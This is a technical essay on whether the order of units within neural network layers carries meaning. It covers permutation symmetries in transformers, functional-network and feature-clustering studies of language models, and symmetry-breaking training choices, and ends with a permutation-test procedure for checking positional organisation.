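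*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with the representational similarity matrix, a common way to describe a whole layer. Each entry in the matrix compares two inputs by multiplying each unit's activations on them and summing the products over all units, so the order of the units can't affect it. Yet Theiss and colleagues constructed ReLU networks that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated matrices, using changes such as adding units that have no effect on the output, duplicating units and rescaling them. Conclusions drawn from the matrix can therefore be independent of the units' order and still depend on which of these equivalent sets of weights a researcher has.

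### Why single units can still be meaningful

A unit's number is arbitrary, but the unit itself generally isn't. The activations of a layer with two units can be drawn as points in a plane, with one axis per unit. Relabelling the units swaps the axes, while a rotation would make each new coordinate a combination of both activations. As the quarter-turn example showed, a nonlinearity applied to each unit separately allows the swap but not, in general, the rotation. The set of axes is therefore special even though their order is arbitrary, and researchers call such a set a privileged basis.

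A purely linear layer has no privileged basis, because the next layer can undo any rotation of it. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) points out that a single unit in such a layer could represent any feature while the network's outputs stayed the same. The claim "this unit responds to French" would then still hold after the units were relabelled, but not after the layer was rotated. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) compares small models with and without a ReLU in the hidden layer. With the ReLU, a researcher can read the weights directly as connections between features and individual units.

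The nonlinearity determines which changes of axes are possible. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which invertible linear transformations before a nonlinearity have an equivalent after it, so that the next layer can undo them. With the S-shaped sigmoid, only permutations qualify. With ReLU, permutations combined with positive rescaling of each unit qualify. They proved that these ReLU transformations are exactly the ones that preserve the set of positive half-axes, one for each unit, and that any other finite set of directions preserved by all of them must also lie along the axes. The symmetry of a ReLU layer therefore distinguishes the unit axes from other directions but doesn't put them in any order.

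Godfrey and colleagues tested this prediction on a small image classifier. They transformed the channels of one layer, froze the network up to that point, and trained the later layers further. Accuracy fell much less after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* also reports experiments in which the later layers had to adapt to a random rotation. It concludes that the basis matters, but that no single basis is needed to reach a given accuracy.

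In a second experiment, Godfrey and colleagues counted how many units of an image classifier matched a concept that people recognise. In a standard ResNet-50, the number fell as they rotated the axes away from the individual units. It did not fall in a version trained without the ReLU at the end of each block, and it rose in ConvNeXt, a different design that also has no nonlinearity at that point. Individual units seem to be more interpretable than arbitrary mixtures only where a nonlinearity acts on each unit separately. The two models without the nonlinearity also had far fewer matching units than the standard ResNet-50 at every rotation.

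*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compares networks by pairing units with similar responses, ignoring their indices. Copies of a small image classifier trained from different seeds were more similar along their unit axes than along randomly rotated ones, and the similarity declined gradually as the rotation increased. Separate training runs therefore tend to produce some of the same individual units.

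An axis can be special without having a single, simple meaning. Godfrey and colleagues also joined the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another. When the connection could only reorder and rescale channels, accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points at all but one layer. With an unrestricted linear connection, accuracy barely fell. They say this gap is consistent with features that are spread over several units, and with units that respond to several unrelated things. Either possibility is a reason to study groups of units as well as single ones.

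### Functional networks in language models

Neuroscientists use the term "functional network" for a set of brain regions that tend to be active together. In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) used independent component analysis (ICA), a method from brain imaging, to look for similar sets in three language models.

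They ran each model on text and recorded the output of the MLP in every layer. They call each coordinate of these outputs a neuron, so by their count GPT-2 has 9,216 neurons. The MLP computes these coordinates from its hidden units, so they are not the hidden units themselves. It then adds them to the residual stream, the vector that each transformer block reads from and adds to.

ICA treats the recorded signals as mixtures of a smaller number of sources that are as statistically independent as possible. In matrix form, X = AS, where X contains the recorded signals, S the sources and A the mixing weights. Each source has one weight for each neuron. Liu and colleagues kept only the neurons with large weights and called the resulting set a functional network.

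To check whether the same sets recur, Liu and colleagues extracted ten template networks from a batch of 100 texts and analysed another 100 texts one at a time. They counted two networks as a match if the number of neurons in both, divided by the number in at least one, was above 0.2. Across four kinds of text, their tables list 2,716 matches for GPT-2, 648 for Qwen2.5-3B and only 19 for ChatGLM3-6B. They suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten components are too few. The drop could also mean that the method finds less stable groups in the larger models.

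They then masked the networks, which means switching off their neurons. On a news classification task, GPT-2 had an accuracy of 86.1%.

| Neurons masked in GPT-2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.1% |
| A random 15% of all neurons | 84.9% |
| Network 3 (57 neurons) | 83.9% |
| Network 5 (36 neurons) | 57.5% |
| All ten networks (under 2% of all neurons) | 55.6% |

Liu and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, keeping only the neurons in the functional networks and masking the rest. GPT-2 still reached 84.6% on the same task with 830 of its 9,216 neurons.

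These results show that some small groups matter far more than their size suggests, but they don't show that each group has its own function. In Qwen2.5-3B, masking ten networks reduced accuracy to zero on five of seven tasks, and Liu and colleagues report that masking severely damaged the larger models' ability to write coherent text. This looks more like a general breakdown than the loss of a particular skill. The random comparison is also weak if the networks contain neurons with unusually large outputs. A better control would mask the same number of neurons with outputs of similar size. Another reason for caution is that *ICA Lens* (2026) reports that standard ICA is unreliable on the activations of modern language models without adjustments, partly because a few tokens produce extremely large values.

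None of these findings depends on the order of the neurons. Liu and colleagues call their overlap measure "spatial similarity", but it only compares the members of two sets. Reordering the neurons in the same way in both networks doesn't change the overlap. ICA doesn't use the order either, since reordering the recorded signals only reorders each source's list of weights.

Liu and colleagues also draw the networks as pictures, with one row for each layer and a bright mark for each active neuron. A mark's row gives the neuron's layer, so their observation that most active neurons lie in deeper layers passes the relabelling check. A mark's horizontal position reflects only the storage order, so a cluster of marks within a row would not by itself indicate a region.

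Later work uses the same vocabulary. *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (2025) uses a variant called spatial ICA to decide which parts of a model to keep when shrinking it. *FNF* (2026) compares functional networks to judge whether two models belong to the same family. In these methods, a network's "spatial pattern" is its list of weights over the neurons. This list lacks the geometry of a brain scan, where each entry belongs to a physical location and neighbouring entries can therefore be meaningful.

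### An atlas made by clustering features

In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) group features instead of neurons, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The features come from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large set.

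For Gemma2-2B, a small model from Google, they used autoencoders with 16,384 features in each of 26 layers. They recorded how strongly each feature responded to sentences from many benchmark datasets, and discarded features that were rarely active or responded too broadly. They then clustered the remaining features by the similarity of their responses, and called each cluster a parcel, the term neuroscientists use for a division of the cortex. A small penalty made the clustering less likely to combine features from distant layers.

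Sun and colleagues tried between 10 and 300 parcels and chose 270, which had the highest combined score for clustering quality, good descriptions and little redundancy. A language model helped rate the descriptions, so 270 partly reflects how easy the parcels were to describe and is not a count of natural parts.

Several tests suggest that the parcels are more than arbitrary clusters. The texts that most strongly activated the same parcel had an average similarity in meaning of 0.638, compared with 0.433 for texts from different parcels. Changing a parcel's activity shifted the model's output in the direction expected from the parcel's description. Parcels could also be matched across three models with much better agreement than random baselines. Sun and colleagues raised Gemma2-2B's refusal rate for harmful requests on one benchmark from 38.3% to 98.6% by adjusting selected parcels.

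All these claims concern which features belong together and what they do, so they pass the relabelling check. The check also applies to the features themselves, because they are the hidden units of the sparse autoencoder and have the same permutation symmetry. Sun and colleagues describe the parcels as "non-spatial sets of latent features" and contrast them with cortical parcels, which are localised regions of continuous tissue. A parcel can include features from several layers. Parcel 14 is not physically between parcels 13 and 15, and placing two parcels side by side in a diagram does not mean that their features are neighbours in the model.

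Sun and colleagues also compare the parcels with recordings of human brain activity, and find that parcel activity helps to predict responses in the cortex while people listen to stories. Although the brain regions have locations, predicting their responses does not give the parcels locations, and Sun and colleagues limit the comparison to functional organisation.

### Maps made by sorting units

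Some researchers give units positions after training, so that a person can see a whole layer at once. Krug, Ratul and colleagues (2022), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps*, did this for image classifiers, which they note have no inherent spatial layout. One of their networks recognises handwritten digits and has a hidden layer of 128 units. They calculated each unit's average activation for each digit, relative to its average over all digits. They placed the units on a flat surface so that units with similar activations were close together, and coloured the surface by the activations for one digit at a time. The results resemble maps of brain activity, with smooth patches of red and blue.

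The smoothness comes from the sorting. If eight units have the scores 6, 2, 3, 8, 5, 7, 4 and 1, in that order, the average difference between neighbours is 3, which is also the average over all possible orderings. Sorting the units by score reduces it to 1. Sorting would produce the same smooth sequence from any starting order, even if the scores had been assigned at random.

The same argument applies to two-dimensional maps. Krug and colleagues calculate positions from the units' activations, not their indices. Shuffling the layer before making the map would not change any unit's activations, so the map would be the same apart from random choices in the layout algorithm. The map therefore contains no information about the stored order. A smooth patch shows that the layer contains units with similar responses, but those units could have had any indices.

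Krug and colleagues compared several layout methods, including a baseline that started from random positions and ignored the activations. In the digit network, this baseline was among the worst on their measures of smoothness and patch size. The comparison shows that the better methods put similar units together. A test of positional organisation would need to compare the stored order with a random one, which this comparison doesn't do.

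A map can mislead even as a picture of similarity, because the size of a patch, like its position, depends partly on the drawing method. One layout method left gaps between groups of units, and the software filled them with colour from the nearest units. This enlarged a red patch, wrongly suggesting that most units were highly active. Krug and colleagues therefore favour a layout that first groups the units by similarity and then spreads them evenly.

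The maps are useful for comparing inputs on the same layout. In one demonstration, Krug and colleagues trained a network on digits after changing the labels of 90% of the zeros to "one". The maps for correctly and wrongly classified zeros looked almost the same, which pointed to the faulty labels. In another, they saved a network after every training step, calculated the layout from its final state and used that layout for all the earlier states. Because the positions stayed fixed, changes in colour showed changes in the units' activity.

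A researcher could check whether a map's neighbourhoods reflect stable similarities rather than chance by calculating the layout from half of the inputs and testing whether neighbours also respond alike on the other half. Even if they do, the result would not be evidence about the units' stored order, because relabelling the units would leave the layout unchanged.

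## Where the symmetry holds in a transformer and what breaks it

In a transformer, the hidden units of the MLPs are numbered, and so are the attention heads, the dimensions inside each head, the coordinates of the residual stream and the tokens of the vocabulary. Some of these can be reordered freely, some only in groups, and some not at all. An index can therefore be arbitrary in one part of a model and have a fixed meaning in another.

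### The numbered parts

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream. Each block then adds the outputs of an attention layer and an MLP to the stream.

The attention layer moves information between tokens through several heads that work in parallel. For every token, a head computes three short vectors from the residual stream, called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies one token's query by another token's key to get a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head uses them to average the values. An output matrix converts the results of all the heads into an update to the residual stream.

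| Part | Reorderings that preserve the function | Meaning of the index by design |
|---|---|---|
| MLP hidden units | Any order, separately in each layer | None |
| Heads with their own keys and values | Any order of whole heads | None |
| Heads that share keys and values | Whole groups, and query heads within a group | Which heads share |
| Value dimensions in a head | Any order within the head | None |
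| Query and key dimensions, no rotary encoding | Any order, the same for both | None |
| Query and key dimensions, rotary encoding | None | A rotation frequency |
| Experts | Any order, with their router rows | None, unless the router groups them |
| Residual-stream coordinates | One order for the whole model | None, unless a fixed encoding is added |
| Token ids | None | A particular token |

MLP hidden units are the simplest case, because the units in each layer can be reordered independently of those in other layers. Sharing an index therefore does not mean that unit 5 of layer 3 and unit 5 of layer 20 are related.

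### Attention heads and experts

An attention layer adds up the contributions of its heads, so reordering the heads doesn't change its output. Zhao and colleagues explain that each head's query, key and value matrices must move with its block of the output matrix.

Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. This saves memory but restricts how the heads can be reordered. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 query heads and 8 sets of keys and values in each layer, and the software assigns query heads 1 to 4 to the first set, 5 to 8 to the second, and so on. Moving head 1 to position 5 would give it the wrong keys and values. The eight groups can change places as wholes, and so can the four query heads within each group. That leaves 8! × (4!)⁸ orderings, or about 4 × 10¹⁵, compared with about 3 × 10³⁵ for 32 independent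 heads.

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. A router chooses them by scoring each expert with its own row of a matrix. The experts can be in any order if their router rows move with them, and the hidden units inside each expert can be reordered separately. Adding the same vector to every router row also changes all the scores for a token by the same amount, so the softmax output stays the same. Zhao and colleagues cite a proof that permutations and these shifts account for all the equivalent settings of the router.

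Some routers limit how the experts can be reordered. DeepSeek-V3 divides its 256 routed experts into eight groups of consecutive experts and first chooses four groups for each token, so moving an expert to another group changes which experts are available together.

### Dimensions inside a head

An attention head computes a query q = W_Q x and a key k = W_K y from the residual-stream vectors x and y of two tokens. Their score is the sum q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ + …, so reordering the dimensions of both in the same way leaves it unchanged. For example, q = (1, 2) and k = (3, 4) give a score of 3 + 8 = 11, and swapping the two dimensions in both vectors gives 8 + 3 = 11.

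Without an encoding of position, much more than reordering is possible. For any invertible matrix G, one can replace W_Q by GW_Q and W_K by (G⁻¹)ᵀW_K. The new score is

(Gq)ᵀ (G⁻¹)ᵀ k = qᵀ Gᵀ (G⁻¹)ᵀ k = qᵀk

so the head attends exactly as before. Individual query and key dimensions are therefore arbitrary here, as well as their order.

In *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, Morrow (2026) counts how many weights this freedom makes redundant. In a single head as wide as the residual stream, half the degrees of freedom in the query and key matrices have no effect on the output. Dividing the same width among H heads reduces the share to 1/(2H), about 1.6% for 32 heads, because G can mix dimensions within a head but not between heads.

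Value dimensions have the same freedom. Replacing a head's value matrix W_V with GW_V and its block W_O of the output matrix with W_O G⁻¹ doesn't change the model's output, because attention averages values over tokens without mixing their dimensions, and G⁻¹ then cancels G. When query heads share a value matrix, all of their output blocks must be multiplied by the same G⁻¹. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which uses such rotations to make models easier to compress, therefore allows one rotation per set of keys and values rather than one per query head.

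An attention head's values, like the activations of a purely linear layer, have no privileged basis, so a claim that value dimension 17 represents French is weaker than the same claim about an MLP hidden unit.

### One order for the residual stream

Every block reads from the residual stream and adds to it, so the stream's coordinates must be in the same order in every block. Suppose the stream holds (1, 2) and a block adds (10, 20), giving (11, 22). Swapping the coordinates of only the block's output gives (1 + 20, 2 + 10) = (21, 12), which isn't a reordering of (11, 22). Swapping the stream's coordinates too gives (22, 11), which is the original sum with its coordinates swapped.

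Relabelling the residual stream thus means applying one permutation to the token vectors, to every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream, and to the normalisation settings in every layer. Coordinate 5 in layer 3 is then still the same coordinate as coordinate 5 in layer 20. In Liu and colleagues' pictures of active neurons, which have one row per layer, a vertical line of marks would therefore show one residual coordinate active in many layers. The line would still be vertical after relabelling.

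The residual stream can often be rotated as well as reordered without changing the model's function, with matching changes to the weights. Many models apply RMSNorm to the stream before each layer, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, and rotation doesn't change that value. RMSNorm also has a separate scale for each coordinate. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* moves these scales into the neighbouring matrices, then aligns two transformers using one rotation or reflection for the whole residual stream. Training can still make the coordinate axes special, because Adam adjusts each weight by that weight's own gradient history and so treats rotated copies differently, though it treats reordered copies the same.

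### Where the index has a fixed meaning

A token's id is the number of the row in the embedding matrix that holds its vector. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, assigns the ids before training. Many tokenizers build their vocabulary by repeatedly joining the most frequent pair of existing pieces and number the new pieces as they go. Low ids then tend to belong to common tokens, so anything that depends on token frequency, such as the length of a token's vector, may vary gradually with the id because of how the tokenizer numbered the tokens.

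Zhou and colleagues had to handle this difference when they built networks that take other networks' weights as input. Their most efficient design assumed that input and output units could be reordered like hidden units, which is usually wrong. They corrected this by adding a label for each input and output position to the first and last weight matrices, and left the hidden units unlabelled.

The attention output before the output matrix also has a fixed layout. The software places the heads' results end to end in blocks, so with 128 dimensions per head, coordinates 1 to 128 come from head 1 and coordinate 300 comes from head 3. The order of the blocks and the order inside each block are arbitrary, but the boundaries between blocks are fixed. All the coordinates in a block use the same attention weights, so neighbouring coordinates are likely to behave more alike than distant ones. Someone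 who treated these coordinates as hidden units of one layer would find positional organisation that comes entirely from the layout.

**Rotary position encoding** gives individual query and key dimensions a meaning. Attention scores as described above don't depend on where in the text the tokens are. Rotary encoding, used by most current open-weight language models, supplies this information by grouping the dimensions of each query and key into pairs and rotating each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Pair j turns by θⱼ radians per token. If R(t) is the matrix that performs all the rotations for position t, the score between a query at position t and a key at position s is

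(R(t)q)ᵀ (R(s)k) = qᵀ R(s − t) k

so it depends on the distance between the tokens and not on their absolute positions.

A formula sets the frequencies θⱼ, which decrease with j. In a common version with 128 dimensions, the first pair completes a full turn about every 6 tokens and the last pair about every 54,000. Swapping two pairs in both the query and the key changes the score, because each pair now turns at the other's speed. Suppose a query and a key both hold (1, 0) in a pair that turns 1 radian per token, and the tokens are 3 apart. The pair contributes cos 3 = −0.99 to the score. In a pair that turns 0.01 radians per token, the same numbers contribute cos 0.03 = 1.00.

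*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) derives which changes remain possible. As before, transform queries by G and keys by some other matrix H. The scores stay the same at every distance τ = s − t if

Gᵀ R(τ) H = R(τ) for all τ.

Setting τ = 0 gives H = (G⁻¹)ᵀ, the condition without rotary encoding. Putting this back into the equation gives R(τ)H = HR(τ), so H must commute with every rotation. Because the pairs turn at different speeds, such a matrix can't mix one pair with another, as *WUSH-KV* (2026) also notes. It can only rotate each pair in its own plane and rescale it. Swapping the two dimensions within a pair is a reflection, so H can't do that either. Therefore, no reordering of the query and key dimensions preserves the function.

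By Morrow's count, the freedom in a head with D query and key dimensions falls from D² to D, or from 16,384 to 128 in the example. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) reports a full characterisation of the symmetries of multi-head attention with rotary encoding. Some models also normalise their queries and keys and multiply each dimension by a learned factor. According to *WUSH-KV*, the only freedom this generally leaves is to reverse the sign of a whole pair.

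The meaning of these indices depends on the storage format. Meta's original Llama code pairs neighbouring dimensions, 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. The widely used Hugging Face version pairs each dimension with the one half a head away, 1 with 65 and 2 with 66, and reorders the query and key weights to match. A researcher looking for smooth changes from one index to the next needs to know which format a file uses.

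**Sinusoidal encodings** affect the residual stream. The original 2017 transformer added a fixed vector of sines and cosines of the token's position to each token's vector. Each pair of coordinates has its own frequency, which decreases with the index. *Inverse-Free Wilson Loops for Transformers* (2025) describes the effect of shifting the text by some number of tokens as a separate rotation within each pair. Reordering the residual stream's coordinates preserves the function only if the table of encodings is reordered in the same way. Models such as GPT-2 instead learn their position vectors from random starting values, so these vectors can be reordered with the other weights and favour no coordinate.

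Neither kind of encoding orders the MLP hidden units. A unit may learn to respond to token position, but it can do so at any index.

### Training choices that leave a trace in the order

Several initialisation and training choices can violate the assumptions of the exchangeability proof for a transformer's MLPs, and each should leave a different pattern.

**Learning rates and masks set by index.** If the learning rate fell steadily from the first unit to the last, the distance units moved from their initial weights would also fall with index, whatever the seed. Using a mask to freeze the first hundred units would produce a sharp step in that distance at index 100.

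Masks that stay fixed throughout training can have a similar effect. If the first half of a layer may read only the first half of its inputs, the two halves will contain different kinds of unit, with a boundary in the middle. If the mask gives each unit its own random set of inputs, neighbours have no more in common than distant units. The trace appears only when one compares several runs that used the same mask, because unit 17 had the same inputs in all of them. (Dropout masks, which change at every step, leave neither pattern.)

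Some training methods are designed to make the first units of a layer usable without the rest. Nested dropout, which Oren Rippel, Michael Gelbart and Ryan Adams proposed in 2014, picks a random number k at each training step and switches off every unit after the first k. If all values of k from 1 to n are equally likely, unit j in a layer of n is on with probability (n − j + 1)/n, so the first unit is always on. The first unit has to be useful alone, and each later unit has to help when added to those before it, so usefulness should decline gradually with the index.

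Matryoshka-style models, named after Russian nesting dolls, apply the same idea with a few chosen widths. MatFormer does this for the MLPs of a transformer, and Google used it for Gemma 3n, a family of models for phones and laptops in which the larger model contains the smaller one. Suppose training picks equally often among the first eighth of the hidden units, the first quarter, the first half and all of them. Units in the first eighth then take part in every training step, those in the second eighth in three-quarters of the steps, those in the second quarter in half, and those in the second half in a quarter. The trace should be a series of jumps at the chosen widths. Training still treats the units within each band alike, so their order within the band should be arbitrary.

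Relabelling the hidden units of such a model leaves the full network's output unchanged but can change the outputs of the smaller networks inside it. In the three-unit example at x = 2, the full network outputs 3 both before and after units 1 and 3 are swapped. The smaller network that uses only the unit at index 1 outputs 6 before the swap and −3 after it.

**Structured initialisation.** Some schemes set the initial weights to fixed patterns instead of independent random numbers. With an identity matrix as the incoming weights, for example, unit i starts as a copy of input i. If the inputs have a meaningful order, such as the pixels along a line, neighbouring units start with related functions and may keep them. Every run also starts with the same unit linked to the same input. Random orthogonal matrices, another common choice, don't cause this, because every order of their rows is equally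 likely even though the rows depend on one another.

**Widening by copying.** To save computation, a developer may train a narrow network first and then widen it by duplicating units. In the example network, the unit (2, −1, −1) could become two units with weights (2, −1, −0.5), which together contribute the same amount. A little noise separates the copies, and further training makes them gradually diverge. If the software appends a copy of a whole layer of 4,096 units, unit i will resemble unit i + 4,096, which a test that compares only immediate neighbours would miss. If it puts each copy next to its original, neighbouring units will be alike in pairs.

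**Pruning and sorting.** Pruning removes the units that matter least by some measure. If the measure ignores the index and the remaining units keep their original order, they are still exchangeable. But software that selects the most important units often returns them ranked by importance. If the developer stores them in that order, importance will decline from the first unit to the last. Programs that group frequently active units together to fit them in faster memory also leave a pattern in the order. Neither reordering changes the network's function, and the same is true of Rüger and Ossen's sorting by bias.

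**Blocks of neighbours.** Quantisation stores weights with fewer digits, often using one shared scale for a block of neighbouring values. Suppose each block holds two values, with the scale set so that the larger is stored as 7 and the other is rounded to a whole number. A value of 0.4 is then rounded to 0 if it shares a block with 7, but stored as 4 if it shares a block with 0.7, because the scale is ten times finer. In the down matrix of an MLP, a block usually contains the outgoing weights of neighbouring hidden units, so one unit's rounding error depends on its neighbours.

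Optimisers can also divide units into blocks. Some save memory by storing their gradient averages in this compressed form, and others process large matrices in separate pieces. If all blocks follow the same rule, whole blocks can still be swapped with each other, and so can units within a block. But two units in the same block may be related differently from two units in different blocks, as in the earlier four-unit example. Any trace this leaves should therefore change abruptly at multiples of the block size, and it is likely to be small.

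A training loss that rewards neighbouring units for responding alike, as in topographic models, breaks the premises on purpose.

### Networks built without the symmetry

In *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024), Lim, Putterman and colleagues designed two kinds of asymmetric network to find out what happens when permutation symmetry is removed.

In the first, called W-Asymmetric, each unit has some incoming weights fixed at random constants during training, in a pattern that differs from unit to unit. A unit can't move to another index because that would require changing the constants there, which are fixed. Lim and colleagues prove that distinct patterns are enough to remove the permutation symmetries of the network's wiring when the constants are zero. In practice, they found that the constants had to be large. In one example, the constants have a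 standard deviation of 1, compared with about 0.03 for the trainable weights at the start of training.

The second design, called σ-Asymmetric, changes the nonlinearity. It multiplies each unit's value by a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on a fixed random mixture of all the units' values:

σ(z) = sigmoid(Fz) ⊙ z

where z is the list of values and F is a random matrix that stays fixed. Since each row of F is different, reordering z and then applying σ no longer gives the same result as applying σ first.

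To measure the effect, Lim and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights and averaged each pair's weights, index by index. They compared the averaged network's test loss, a measure of its error, with the mean loss of the original two. In ordinary networks the averaged network's loss is usually much higher, because the same index holds unrelated units in the two networks. The existing method Git Re-Basin reorders one network's units to match the other's before averaging. Lim and colleagues averaged the asymmetric pairs, which shared the same fixed constants, without reordering.

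| Network | Standard | After Git Re-Basin | σ-Asymmetric | W-Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet image classifier | 3.287 | 2.041 | 2.521 | 0.934 |
| The same, eight times wider | 2.640 | 0.509 | 1.492 | 0.031 |
| Graph network | 1.475 | 0.269 | 0.901 | 0.095 |

In the wide W-Asymmetric ResNets, the increase in loss almost disappears. The fixed weights seem to give each index much the same role in both runs. Lim and colleagues found further support for this when they trained simple networks to predict an image classifier's accuracy from a single long list of its weights. The predictions explained 33% of the variation in accuracy for standard ResNets and 59% for W-Asymmetric ones. However, predictors that ignore the order of the units also improved, one of them from 86% to 94%, so more informative indices don't explain all of the improvement.

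Lim and colleagues also followed the straight line from each network's initial weights to its trained weights and checked whether the training loss kept falling along the whole line. It did for all 300 W-Asymmetric ResNets but only 26% of standard ones. Asymmetric networks could take longer to train, though, especially with settings that made them less like standard networks.

Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, show that provably removing the symmetry doesn't always make networks easier to average. They repeated the W-Asymmetric experiment with the fixed weights set to zero. The proof by Lim and colleagues applies to this case, yet averaging two such networks worked about as badly as averaging two standard ones, and reordering the units first helped about as much as it does for standard networks.

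Their explanation is that different units can still learn the same functions from real data. A unit that receives no input from one pixel can usually get similar information from the pixels around it. Any unit can then take on nearly any role, and the random initial weights determine which one does. Large fixed weights make some roles harder for a unit to learn than others. Bürgin and colleagues measure this difficulty by how large the trainable weights must be to produce the role. A unit whose fixed weights already point towards one feature needs only small trainable weights to detect it, but large ones to detect another.

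This works less well when the data are simple. If the inputs vary in only k independent directions, the constants of m units have to share a k-dimensional space, and some pairs end up close together. Bürgin and colleagues show that the smallest gap between two units shrinks roughly in proportion to m^(−2/k) as units are added. For 64 units, this factor is 1/64 when k = 2 but 0.77 when k = 32. When they trained 64-unit networks on artificial data and averaged them in pairs, training accuracy fell by 46.4 percentage points for k = 2, 15.7 for k = 8 and 6.1 for k = 32. Each figure comes from only two pairs of networks, but the figures follow the predicted order.

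The same argument explains why Lim and colleagues had little success when they fixed only the biases. A bias is a single number, so the units' constants are crowded together on a line. Bürgin and colleagues also point out that strong fixed weights keep units close to their random constants, which prevents them from learning some features well.

In these networks, an index can have a stable meaning without any positional organisation. Unit 17 may do the same job in every run that uses the same constants, but its constants are unrelated to those of unit 18, so there is no reason for the two to have similar functions. If each run drew a new mask and new constants, the units would be exchangeable again, by the same argument as for dropout. Breaking the symmetry makes a meaningful order possible, but neighbouring units become similar only if something in the design or training links neighbours.

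### A checklist applied to Llama 3.1 8B

Anyone testing a claim about order can check these points for the model in question. Llama 3.1 8B is a useful example because Meta published its weights and a long technical report in July 2024, but not the full training code. The table assumes the claim is about MLP hidden units.

| Question | Answer for Llama 3.1 8B | Disclosed? |
|---|---|---|
| Can the units be reordered? | Yes. Each of the 32 layers has a gated MLP with 14,336 hidden units | Yes |
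| Do the initial weights favour any index? | Unknown | No |
| Does the optimiser treat all units alike? | Probably. Meta used AdamW, a variant of Adam, for its 405B model and a similar recipe for the smaller ones | Partly |
| Did training use fixed masks, nested widths or a spatial loss? | None reported | Not ruled out explicitly |
| Did Meta widen or prune the model? | None reported | Not ruled out explicitly |
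| Did anyone sort the units before release? | Unknown | No |
| Do blocks of neighbours share a scale? | Not in the original 16-bit weights, though many compressed copies use such blocks | Yes, for the released weights |

The missing answers don't suggest that Meta did anything unusual, so it is reasonable to start by assuming ordinary random initialisation and AdamW, which would make the hidden units exchangeable. But if a test found a clear pattern in the units' order, an unreported sorting step or an unusual initialisation could explain it as well as learned organisation could.

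The answers depend on the part of the model and the version. A claim about query or key dimensions fails at the first question, because rotary encoding fixes their order. The answer on pruning is different for Llama 3.2 3B, because Meta made that model by pruning Llama 3.1 8B and training the result further. Zhu and colleagues identified which layers of the larger model its layers came from. A researcher testing the smaller model would also need to know the order in which the pruning software stored the units it kept.

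Fully open models make it easier to check whether any step in training depends on a unit's index. For example, the research institute Ai2 released the training code, data and intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo 2 models, so a researcher can look up how the weights were initialised.

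## How to test whether position within a layer carries function

Published training code can show whether any step depends on a unit's index. A researcher can also test the finished weights, even if the training code is private. The researcher measures some property of every unit in a layer, such as how strongly it responds to French, and compares the stored order with many random orders of the same units. If the stored order looks no more organised than the random ones, the measurement gives no reason to think that position matters.

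### The null hypothesis

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, which describes what the data would look like if the effect being tested for did not exist. Here the null hypothesis is that, given the trained units in a layer, every ordering of them was equally likely. The test holds the units and their behaviour fixed and treats only their order as random.

The null hypothesis for a hidden layer has much better support than in many fields, where it is a convention. The exchangeability proof shows that it is true, apart from possible effects of rounding, if initialisation is invariant and training is permutation-equivariant. A correct test will then reject it no more often than its stated error rate, however large the layer. By contrast, a drug trial may start from the assumption that a drug has exactly no effect, although nobody believes this, and a large enough trial would almost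 certainly reject it.

A sound rejection is therefore evidence of how the weights were produced. Unless the result is a fluke, either a premise failed, for example because training used a spatial loss, or someone reordered the units afterwards, such as by sorting them after pruning. The rejection doesn't show that the order helps the network compute, since shuffling the units along with their weights leaves every output unchanged.

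The null hypothesis allows the units to depend on one another, though statisticians often state it more strictly. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, assume that observations are independent and identically distributed, which trained units are not. But Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, prove that the test is valid under a weaker condition, which exchangeable units meet because reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

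### The procedure

1. Before looking at the order, choose the property to measure, the units that count as neighbours, the statistic, and the direction that would support the claim.
2. Measure the property for every unit and compute the statistic for the stored order.
3. Reorder the units at random, each with all its weights, and compute the statistic again. Do this T times.
4. Count the reorderings whose statistic is at least as extreme as the stored order's. If there are b of them, report p = (1 + b) / (T + 1).

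The first step matters because a researcher can look for many patterns in a layer. Someone who tries neighbourhoods of 1, 5, 20 and 100 units and reports only the best result has run four tests, and will get a small p-value by chance more often than with a single test. One remedy is to explore half the MLP layers freely, choose a single test, and apply it to the other half. This works because, under the null hypothesis, the order of units in one MLP layer carries no information about the order in another.

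The third step doesn't require running the network again, because relabelling a unit doesn't change its activations. Shuffling the list of measured values is enough. If each unit has several measurements, they must move together. If the statistic uses a table of similarities between units, the same reordering must apply to both its rows and its columns.

The p-value includes the added 1 because, under the null hypothesis, the stored order is one of the equally likely orders. If there are no ties, its statistic is then equally likely to have any rank among all T + 1 values, so b is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to T. With T = 99, p is at most 0.05 when b is 4 or less, which happens in the intended 5% of cases.

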